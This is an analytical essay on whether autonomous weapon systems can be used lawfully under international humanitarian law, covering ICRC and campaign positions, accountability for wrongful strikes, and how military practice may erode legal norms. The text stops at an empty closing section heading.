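# Autonomous weapons and the erosion of international humanitarian law

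## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does the law of war require of its user?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after a person activates it. Stop Killer Robots (a coalition of campaign groups), Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argue that leaving such weapons unregulated will weaken the legal limits on force in war. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose a new treaty, saying existing law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

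International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Both camps accept that it covers autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether its general rules, which presuppose a human weighing up a particular attack, are sufficient on their own. According to an American working paper of 4 November 2026, quoted by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and well-used autonomy can lower the risk to civilians. The ICRC replies that IHL does not sufficiently address the specific risks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that United Nations talks that month ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and that talks will continue until 2028.

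### From activation to strike

The definition used here follows the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, revised December 2025). In that definition, a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure some physical feature of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement, weight or an electromagnetic signal. Software, or the fuse in a crude device, compares the reading with a target profile, which is a generalized pattern such as the radar signature of a type of warship. If the two match, the weapon strikes without anyone having to approve that particular strike.

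The user therefore chooses some aspects of the attack, and the surroundings determine the rest. Suppose a soldier launches a munition that circles over an area for two hours, with a target profile matching a utility truck that enemy troops have taken over. The soldier knows the area, the time limit and the profile, but not which truck will come along, on which road, at what minute, or who will be standing next to it. It may be a similar truck full of fleeing civilians, which is the ICRC's example of a profile that carries a high risk of error. An artillery crew shelling a crossroads may also be wrong about what is there, but the crew has chosen the place and time of the strike.

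Better sensors narrow this gap in knowledge but do not close it. Even a flawless sensor triggers a strike on whatever fits the profile, including a civilian's truck of the same make. However accurate the weapon is, its user cannot know at launch exactly what it will later strike.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine that explodes under a certain weight meets it, so the ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. AI matters because machine learning can make a weapon's behaviour opaque to its user or change that behaviour after launch, and the behaviour of a large swarm may be predictable only in terms of probabilities.

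The campaigners define the weapons in nearly the same way. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* describes them as systems that apply force based on sensor inputs "rather than an immediate human command", and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* uses similar wording. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* reserves the phrase "killer robots" for the autonomous weapons the coalition wants banned, so a ship's defensive gun can be an autonomous weapon without being a killer robot.

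### Weapons already in service, and near relatives

Several kinds of autonomous weapon are in use. Besides mines, the ICRC lists close-in weapon systems, which are rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles; active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and shells just before they reach an armoured vehicle; sensor-fused munitions, which detect a vehicle below them and fire at it; and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Some of these weapons have an autonomous mode that the operator can switch on or off.

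Armed forces have mostly placed tight limits on their use of autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, users typically direct them only at objects such as missiles, military radars and warships. The weapons mostly operate where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many stay fixed in one place, and almost all have a human operator who watches in real time and can step in. Mines are the major exception. Armies laid them with far fewer restraints, and the harm to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC does not consider the usual limits fully sufficient even where armies observe them. It also sees pressure to loosen them, which is relevant to whether the law itself is weakening.

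A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot picks each target and gives the order to fire. The ability to steer itself, or to lock on to a target that a person has already designated, does not make a weapon autonomous in the relevant sense either. Stop Killer Robots also excludes rifle sights such as SmartShooter's SMASH, which track a target but fire at an operator's command, and weapons that recognise targets automatically but need an operator's approval before they attack. The coalition concedes that outsiders find it hard to verify which of a system's functions are autonomous, and to what degree. This is a weakness in the category, because removing the approval step could turn an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one without visibly changing the hardware.

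Decision-support systems propose or rank targets for a human, who then decides, and are not themselves weapons. Examples include Israel's Lavender and Habsora ("the Gospel") and the American Project Maven. Stop Killer Robots accepts that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover these systems, although it worries that operators trust their output too readily. Public discussion often confuses the two categories, but Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) distinguishes them. It reports autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, and attributes the harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran to "military AI more broadly". Evidence about Lavender may show how armies behave when software speeds up targeting, but it does not show how autonomous weapons perform.

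### The rules and where they come from

The rules on attacks come mainly from Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and from customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The difference matters because some important military powers never joined the treaty. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified, while Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Customary law still binds all six, and it includes the treaty's core rules. The customary rule numbers below come from the ICRC's study of customary law.

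| Rule | What the attacker must do | Protocol I | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives | Arts 48, 51, 52 | 1, 7 |
| Protection of people out of the fight | Spare those who are surrendering, or defenceless through wounds or sickness | Art. 41 | 47 |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Aim at a specific military objective, by means whose effects the attacker can limit | Art. 51(4) | 11–13 |
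| Proportionality | Refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Arts 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 |
| Precautions in attack | Verify targets, choose means that spare civilians, cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Art. 57 | 15–21 |
| Ban on indiscriminate weapons | Never use a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit | Art. 51(4) | 71 |

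Distinction depends on status, which can change. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature. A hotel contributes by its use only while troops sleep in it, and a bridge may contribute by its purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. Under the Protocol, a person, or an object normally used for civilian purposes, is presumed to be civilian in case of doubt. Much of the ICRC's case rests on the difference between objects that are military by nature and those that are military only temporarily, because a target profile records what an object looks like, not how someone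 is currently using it.

To judge proportionality, the attacker must compare the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage before striking. A strike that kills civilians may therefore be lawful, and a strike may be unlawful even if it happens to kill none. Indirect harm counts if it is reasonably foreseeable, for instance when damage to a power station cuts off a hospital's electricity. Speculative advantage does not count. States disagree about whether the advantage of several strikes can be counted together, which matters for a weapon that may strike ten times in one flight. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and others measure the advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC would let the user combine the advantage only where the strikes form part of one finite operation, such as an assault on the radars of a single air-defence system. Otherwise, each strike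 must be justified separately.

The duty of precaution requires only what is feasible, meaning practically possible given the circumstances, including military considerations. It continues after launch, so the attacker must keep doing everything feasible to call off an attack that has become unlawful. The ICRC infers that the law may require a commander to use a different weapon if one is available that would let a person intervene in time.

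The ban on indiscriminate means covers a weapon across all its normal or expected uses, and a weapon that breaches it is unlawful everywhere. The ban on indiscriminate methods applies to a single attack, so a munition that detects troop carriers might be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a road where civilian vehicles could be expected to set it off.

All these duties fall on people. The ICRC objects to saying that an autonomous weapon makes a "decision", because a human always decides to launch it and must judge whether the attack is lawful. Views differ on when that attack begins. The ICRC holds that each selection and engagement of a target is a separate attack, and that every one begins at activation, the last point at which anyone is certain to be exercising judgment. On that reading, the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful,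 over the whole area and period of use, allowing for foreseeable changes. People disagree about whether any user can do this outside very controlled settings.

Article 36 of the Protocol also obliges its parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat this review if the weapon changes in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets, as it might through machine learning. Article 36 does not bind the six states above, though the ICRC considers such reviews essential for every army.

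The other provision is the Martens clause, which appears in Article 1(2) of the Protocol and in the Geneva Conventions. It is named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers read it as a reminder that customary law continues to apply, and others as a standard that could by itself count against a weapon.

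### What the three organisations want

Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* describes a coalition formed in October 2012 that has more than 300 member organisations. The coalition wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control and all autonomous weapons that target people. By meaningful human control it means, roughly, that users understand the weapon and the setting well enough to predict its effects and make a real moral and legal judgment. A weapon does not meet this standard if nobody can limit where or how long it operates, or if its type of target can change mid-mission without human approval. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal under rules meant to maintain such control.

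Like the coalition, Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control or target people, and to regulate the rest. It was a founding member of the coalition and coordinated it until 2021, so their agreement should count as one position. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the UN talks, Human Rights Watch backed limits on the type of target, the time and area of operation, and the number of engagements.

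The ICRC, which is not part of the campaign, is a neutral body founded in 1863 that protects and assists victims of war. The Geneva Conventions grew out of its work. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* states that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. It would prohibit those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are those designed or used to target people directly. The rest could strike only objects that are military objectives by nature, in places without civilians, within limits on duration, area and number of strikes, and under human supervision wherever feasible. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) provides treaty language for the anti-personnel ban. Modelled on the law of landmines, the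 ban would cover any weapon set off by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person.

The organisations support the ban on autonomous weapons that target people for somewhat different reasons. Stop Killer Robots objects to these weapons "even when used with human control", because sorting people, including soldiers, through sensors treats them as objects. The ICRC shares the ethical concern but relies more on the law. It finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously risk striking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC acknowledges that a rigorous Article 36 review should already lead states to adopt many of the limits it proposes, but it argues for a treaty because existing law leaves some questions open and states read different limits into the same rules.

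## Can a weapon that picks its own targets be used lawfully, and who answers when it kills wrongly?

According to the ICRC, a commander can lawfully use some autonomous weapons, but only where little of legal importance can change between launch and strike. It reasons that the user must judge every possible strike when activating the weapon. Nobody can do that for an open-ended set of strikes, so the commander has to limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

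The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) takes the law to require control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not always direct control over the weapon itself. A ship's gun that fires only at objects with the speed and course of an incoming missile can probably meet that requirement on the open sea, because little else there moves that way.

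### Where advance judgment breaks down

A tank is a military objective when the commander launches the weapon and will almost certainly still be one an hour later, but a soldier may stop being a lawful target within seconds, by surrendering or by collapsing from a wound. The ICRC points out that there is no agreed gesture of surrender. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to fire. The ICRC adds that an army that released a swarm unable to tell the difference might breach the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors).

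Civilians who fight for a time are no easier to identify as lawful targets. Someone who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy takes a direct part in hostilities and is a lawful target for as long as that lasts. Someone who steals them for private gain remains a protected civilian, even though both thieves may move in exactly the same way.

Objects in temporary military use raise the same difficulty. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A bridge that enemy troops are about to cross is harder still, because the attacker has to judge the enemy's intentions, which no target profile records. A submarine's sonar signature is hard to confuse with a merchant ship's and indicates a military target fairly consistently over time. But even a weapon that targets only military objects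 can face the problems of targeting people, because a tank's crew can surrender and a weapon that recognises only tanks would not detect it.

Proportionality is hard to calculate in advance because both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage depend on circumstances at the moment of attack. The expected harm depends on who is near the target, and the commander does not know exactly where or when the weapon will strike. In a city it also depends on what the target is connected to, such as a water main or a power line. The military advantage varies too, because destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying an identical tank far behind the front.

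The commander also cannot make up for this simply by building precautions into the machine. In the ICRC's view, timers, self-deactivation devices and instructions issued before the attack do not by themselves fulfill the duty of precaution, because the duty continues after launch. The enemy will also be trying to jam, hack or deceive the weapon, so good test results may not carry over to the battlefield.

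### A detector that is right 99 times in 100

How often an autonomous weapon strikes the wrong target depends on its surroundings as much as on the machine. Suppose an area contains 5 enemy vehicles and 500 civilian ones, and a loitering weapon inspects each vehicle once and strikes every one it classifies as hostile. Its detector recognises 99% of the enemy vehicles and misreads 1% of the civilian ones as hostile. On average, it makes 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 correct strikes and 500 × 0.01 = 5 wrong ones. About half of the strikes hit civilian vehicles, even though the detector classifies 99% of all vehicles correctly, because there are a hundred times as many civilian vehicles as enemy ones.

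| Civilian vehicles in the area | Expected correct strikes | Expected wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 4.95 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 500 | 4.95 | 5 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 4.95 | 50 | 9% |

Keeping civilians out of the area prevents the wrong strikes without any improvement in the detector. With 500 civilian vehicles present, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 to bring wrong strikes down to one in a hundred.

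In practice, a detector that mistakes one model of van for an army truck will probably do so every time, and a weapon that circles for hours could misidentify the same car on any of several passes. But a person who checked the ten or so flagged vehicles before each strike might catch most of the mistakes if they had enough time and were willing to doubt the software.

The commander in this example cannot treat the five wrong strikes as incidental damage to be weighed against the enemy vehicles destroyed, because the weapon would be attacking the civilian vehicles themselves. On the ICRC's reading, launching it among so many civilian vehicles would be an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC asks only that users can predict the effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and does not name an error rate at which a launch becomes unlawful. In practice, use is moving towards the lower rows of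 the table. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported a warning that armies now use these weapons in "broader environments", with more risk to civilians.

### The case that autonomy spares civilians

Michael Schmitt, then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, also treats the surroundings as decisive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), he accused Human Rights Watch, whose report had called for a ban, of confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a chosen target inside a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, he argued, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack a tank formation in remote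 desert or warships far from shipping routes, but not targets on a road with mixed traffic.

The ICRC and Schmitt therefore agree about the desert and the road, but differ over how much of a commander's judgment can be programmed into a weapon in advance. Schmitt suggests that people could set a maximum level of civilian harm for, say, a strike on a tank. They would set it very conservatively and adjust it for the area and the phase of the war. Software might then raise the limit if it found tanks massed together or heading for the front. People could also program the level of doubt at which the weapon must hold its fire. The ICRC replies that judgments about status depend too much on context to express as numbers. Schmitt himself thought the doubt threshold would be "highly challenging" to program, and that machines were unlikely in the near future to make robust assessments of military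 advantage. His method looks workable for a tank on a known front over an hour or two, but much weaker for a weapon that roams a city all day, where the ICRC's limits and Schmitt's own conditions would often give the same answer.

Schmitt argues more forcefully that the law holds machines to the same standard as people, which is reasonableness rather than perfection. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq from close range, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. Soldiers also fire at targets beyond visual range, where they cannot read a face or see a white flag, and nobody seriously calls those weapons unlawful in themselves. Compassion restrains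 some soldiers, but others commit massacres out of fear and hatred.

The duty to choose the least harmful means strengthens this argument. The law already forbids a commander from using an autonomous weapon if they expect it to harm more civilians than an available human-operated weapon that would be as effective and pose no great risk to its operator. If the commander expects the autonomous weapon to harm fewer civilians, a ban would remove the safer option. Schmitt also called a ban premature because no such weapons had "even left the drawing board", but they are now in use.

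The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman based a policy on the same comparison. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they argued that a ban would replace whatever dangers the weapons pose with a less visible one, that nobody would develop automation that could make force more precise. They would start with easier settings, such as missile defence, where machines fight machines, or attacks on submarines, where few civilians are near. States would then work out shared standards as the technology grew. They also expected someone to sell a weapon that fires at anything shooting, regardless of civilians nearby, and noted that such weapons are much easier to build than lawful ones. This seems to be a problem for their proposal, which depends on states choosing restraint while rivals field the kind that is easier to build. In *Armed Robots*, an article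 in The New Republic, they conceded that no one can say with certainty how much automation would reduce the harm of war, but thought it wrong to give up gains before knowing their size.

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks, gives examples of such gains. Munitions can destroy or disable themselves after a set time. Software can spot civilians in hours of surveillance video, or estimate the damage a bomb will do. More accurate weapons need fewer shots and smaller warheads. In Vietnam, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Robots that take the enemy's first shots and guns that intercept incoming mortar rounds give soldiers time to think before they fire back.

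Most of this is evidence for precision, and little of it supports letting a weapon choose its target. People chose the bridge at Thanh Hoa, and the video and damage-estimation tools are decision-support software. The closest examples of a weapon choosing its target are the mortar interceptor and a munition whose parts seek out individual tanks, and both are aimed at military objects. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) listed separately the use of autonomy to engage targets the commander "did not know of" at activation. The dispute is about that use, and we can infer little about it from the benefits of a guided bomb.

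The critics have no better data. The ICRC wrote in June 2026, without giving figures, that the most technologically sophisticated wars had brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" and no better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning against promises of clean war, but those wars also involved ordinary bombs, decision-support software and commanders' choices about how much civilian harm to accept, so the total harm does not reveal the effect of autonomous targeting. In Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer with the organisation, grants that soldiers and police often commit egregious violations, but says "it would be worse to replace them with machines", because people are at least able to respect rights. Her argument is a reason to care who does the killing, but it does not show that more civilians would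 die if machines did it.

A useful test would compare autonomous and human-operated strikes on similar targets in similar places, and count the civilians harmed for each military objective destroyed. It would have to include strikes made under jamming and deception. It would also have to record what each autonomous weapon replaced, since one that harms fewer civilians than an artillery barrage may still harm more than a piloted drone. All strikes would need to be counted, because a weapon with half the error rate does more harm if its low price leads an army to use it three times as often. Armies hold most of these records. Until they release them, the claim that autonomy protects civilians will remain plausible for some settings but unproven for crowded ones.

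### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the classic version of the accountability problem in "Killer Robots" (2007). He argued that a war is fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. A designer who warned the buyer that the weapon might behave unpredictably is hardly to blame when it does. A commander's orders determine less of what a machine does as it learns and chooses more for itself. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody should send such weapons to war. He was writing about machines with considerable independence, and his argument is much weaker against a munition that reacts to one radar signature.

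Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic turned this into a legal argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. A machine has none, and a commander who sends one against enemy troops may not have intended to kill civilians. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes, but only if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. That doctrine is hard to apply when the subordinate is a machine that cannot commit a crime, behaves in ways its superior cannot foresee and feels no punishment.

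Civil suits face other obstacles. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that American law shields a military contractor from claims over a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. Another exception bars claims arising from combat. Relatives of people killed on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued the United States and the makers of the ship's combat system, but an American appeals court applied this exception and ruled against them in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

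The 2025 report keeps the core of the earlier argument and treats the gap as a breach of the human right to a remedy. It adds that no one can currently reconstruct how a deep learning system reached a particular output, which makes errors harder to foresee and to prove. Human Rights Watch also fears that operators will take more risks if they expect the manufacturer to be blamed. It accepts that people who deliberately use such a weapon to kill unlawfully could face prosecution, but it is concerned about deaths that no one intended or foresaw.

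However, command responsibility may be the wrong doctrine to start from, because a commander fires a missile rather than supervising it like a junior officer. Schmitt argues that anyone who launches an autonomous weapon into a situation where excessive civilian harm is likely has personally broken the rule of proportionality. The duty the ICRC describes, to judge every strike at activation, also falls directly on the person who launches the weapon. The ICRC likens launching a weapon with no idea how it will behave to firing blind. On this view, the unpredictability that Human Rights Watch treats as the commander's excuse is often the commander's fault.

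Breaking a rule of war is not always a war crime, and much depends on whether recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is enough. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted in the Galić case (2003) that a reckless attack on civilians can count as a wilful one. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter, normally requiring that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. In the invented example, the chance of at least one wrong strike is above 99% with 500 civilian vehicles in the area, and about 40% with 50. A prosecutor might persuade the court that the commander in the 500-vehicle case knew what would happen. The commander in the 50-vehicle case took a risk that could be criminal under a recklessness standard but would probably not meet the court's standard.

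States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. In law, this closes much of the accountability gap, but in practice victims can seldom sue a foreign state and usually depend on their own government to take up the claim. Iran did so after the Vincennes case, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian dead, though no member of the crew ever stood trial.

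The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed building on state responsibility with "war torts". In 2016 she argued that states should be liable for serious violations caused by autonomous weapons, whether or not any person is criminally to blame. In 2022 she went further, proposing that states pay for civilian harm in war even when the attack was lawful. The second proposal matters more here because a reasonable mistake breaks no rule and so creates no ordinary duty to compensate. No treaty yet contains such a scheme. Better records could help prove what happened. The United States (2019) told the UN talks that the new technology could make possible violations easier to investigate. A log of sensor data would at least show what the weapon struck and when, even if the software's reasoning remained unclear.

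These replies still leave a gap in criminal liability for deaths that no one foresaw or could reasonably have been expected to foresee. The Vincennes case suggests that this gap exists even without autonomous weapons. Autonomy could widen it, because one hidden flaw can affect every copy of a weapon and responsibility is divided among the developer, the legal reviewer and the commander. Payment would help the families but would not answer Sparrow's complaint that no one deserves the blame. The size of the gap also depends on how states read the duty at activation. If commanders must vouch for every strike, most wrongful deaths can be traced to someone who should not have launched the weapon. If they need only show that the weapon passed its tests and the area looked suitable, the law would hold no one at fault for many of those deaths.

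## Does unregulated autonomy weaken the law itself?

Warnings that autonomous weapons will erode the law of war can mean three things. Armies may obey a rule less often, while everyone still agrees on what it requires. They may still endorse the rule but interpret it more loosely, for instance by treating a ten-second glance at a screen as a sufficient check on a target. Or the rule may lose its legal force, so that conduct it used to forbid becomes lawful. Loss of legal force is rare, because states have to amend a treaty or come to accept that the old rule no longer binds them. Looser interpretation is much easier, because the rules on attack depend on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and lawyers judge what a reasonable commander would do partly by what commanders usually do.

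The ICRC warned in the main part of its position paper that AI in targeting, swarms, growing autonomy and a wider range of targets and places of use "risk eroding existing limitations on the use of" autonomous weapons. In the executive summary of a later version, it described the limitations at risk as those that IHL provides. The first wording could also cover limits that armies observe only in practice. Armies mostly aim autonomous weapons at military objects, away from civilians. An army that abandoned this practice would depart from the law only if the law required it, and states disagree about whether it does.

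Stop Killer Robots blames governments as well as weapons for the threat to international law. In August 2026 it wrote that new military technology was "threatening core and longstanding principles of international law", and it urged states not to let "those who prefer eroding norms to building them" block a treaty. The coalition pointed to Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but did not explain how using a weapon in one war would change a rule that applies in all wars.

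### How routine might change a rule

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that whatever an army finds useful can become its idea of what is right. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour and distinguish two kinds. Fundamental norms, such as the protection of civilians, concern what is morally or legally right, and states argue about them in public. Procedural norms concern what works inside an organisation, such as speed, efficiency, obeying orders and keeping one's own troops alive. Most scholars had assumed that procedures carry out the fundamental norms, but Bode and Huelss argue that procedural norms also shape fundamental ones.

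Suppose engineers build a missile-defence system that ranks threats itself because people are too slow. Trainers teach crews to trust the ranking, since a crew that hesitates may lose its ship. After some years, "human control" in that unit means having a few seconds to press a cancel button. Other armies buy the system and its manual. When diplomats later meet to define human control, they are reluctant to choose a definition that would rule out equipment their own forces have used for decades.

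Bode and Huelss's main example is American drone strikes. The strikes suited the military and were popular at home (75% of American voters approved of them in a 2013 poll), so they were hard to challenge even though their legality was disputed. But these drones had human pilots, so the example shows how a military practice becomes normal, but not whether autonomy has the same effect. Bode and Huelss also acknowledge that militaries may resist autonomy, since they are built around control, and that the American military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. Their 2018 article is more a proposal for research than a test of the idea.

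### What happened to the operators of air defences

Bode and Tom Watts, a lecturer in international relations, looked for evidence in weapons that armies had used for decades. For *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they catalogued 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states. They recorded how each system's automatic functions had grown and, where they could, how fast it reacts and how many targets it can track. They then examined five disasters: three airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two allied warplanes shot down by American Patriot missiles in 2003.

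Bode and Watts found that operators had moved from actively controlling the weapon to supervising it. In automatic mode, several short-range systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it. Russia's long-range S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. The operator may still be able to abort, but has hardly any time to decide whether to. Bode and Watts call the remaining job both minimal and "impossibly complex", because a person who does almost nothing most of the time must suddenly spot the one case the software has got wrong.

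The US Army had grown so confident in the automatic mode of its Patriot missile-defense system that it cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. It also knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but kept promising a technical fix. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down. The software's criteria covered missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and the jet did not answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. Nine days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. The two incidents killed three airmen and were 2 of the system's 11 engagements in the war.

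The army then required Patriot crews to get specific permission from air force controllers before firing, which largely took the weapon out of the fight. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy spent seven years studying how crews misread their displays, and redesigned them. Bode and Watts regard these as tactical fixes that never led anyone to ask whether more automation was a good idea. Still, they show that routine practice can also move towards more human control. A military can correct its practice when it sees the mistake and cares about the victims. It may be slower to do so when the victims are foreign civilians on the ground, whose deaths nobody counts.

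The best evidence that standards have shifted is that even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Bode and Watts see this as a sign of how normal thin supervision has become. But the campaign's reasons were that these weapons fire at munitions, work within tight limits and let a person override them. People may reasonably accept less supervision over a weapon that shoots at rockets than over one that targets people, in which case standards have not shifted.

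The study has other limits. Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and could not see the orders under which crews operate. They chose the five incidents because something had gone wrong, and the weapons did not always fire automatically. The captain of the Vincennes ordered the shot himself, and Bode and Watts think the Iranian crew that destroyed a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 was probably using manual mode. They therefore make a strong case that the operator's role shrank, but a weaker one that states came to regard this smaller role as the right standard for other weapons. They do not address whether armies now interpret distinction or proportionality differently.

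Their later work makes bolder claims but is more hopeful. In the 2022 book *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss conclude that air defence systems have already "incrementally changed use-of-force norms". In his *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament, Watts announced a further study with Bode on loitering munitions, which are a better test because they search for targets. Bode and colleagues (2023) argued that states could still create new legal norms if a group of them started a process outside the UN talks. On this view, the drift is reversible, but only through deliberate action.

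### Submarines and blinding lasers

Bode and Huelss (2017) cite unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War as a case of practice undermining an agreed norm. In 1936 the main naval powers reaffirmed a rule that applied to both submarines and surface ships. A warship could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was close enough to make them safe. Germany accepted the rule the same year.

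The rule suited surface ships, but a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage, concealment, and it had no room for survivors. Merchant ships soon carried guns and radioed the position of any submarine they saw. Germany moved to sinking ships without warning within months of the outbreak of war. In May 1940 the British Admiralty ordered its submarines to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

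After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarine fleet. It declined to find him guilty over attacks on armed British merchant ships. But it held that he had broken the 1936 rule because his submarines sank neutral ships in declared war zones and he ordered crews not to rescue survivors. The tribunal based no part of his ten-year sentence on these breaches, citing the British order and the American campaign in the Pacific.

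Compliance with the rule had collapsed, but it was still legally binding, since the judges applied it in 1946. Breaking it, however, no longer had consequences. Interpretations of the rule also loosened. The US Navy's legal handbook has since allowed submarines to sink enemy merchant ships without warning if the ships are part of the enemy's war effort and following the 1936 procedure would endanger the submarine or defeat its mission. This is the strongest historical support for the erosion argument, because submarines worked best when their users ignored the rule, and this put the rule under lasting pressure.

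Unrestricted submarine warfare gives less support to Bode and Huelss's mechanism, in which design choices and training manuals gradually change a rule. Governments and admirals quickly gave express orders to abandon the rule. It was already in a treaty that all the main belligerents had accepted, so having a treaty in place beforehand is not enough to protect a rule.

The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, has largely held. States agreed on it in 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially harmful weapons. The protocol forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ICRC cites it as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before it spreads. Some countries had been developing such lasers, but none depended on them.

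The ban on blinding lasers probably held because armies gave up little. They kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover accidental blinding from legitimate uses. The submarine rule required navies to give up surprise. Autonomy looks more like the submarine case, because it can be used in many kinds of weapon and offers a large advantage by letting a drone keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link. China called in 2016 for a protocol modelled on the laser ban, according to Bode and Huelss, but did not define the weapons it meant. A ban limited to weapons that target people would be closer to the laser precedent, though it would still be a real sacrifice for armies that want drones to hunt infantry.

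### Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

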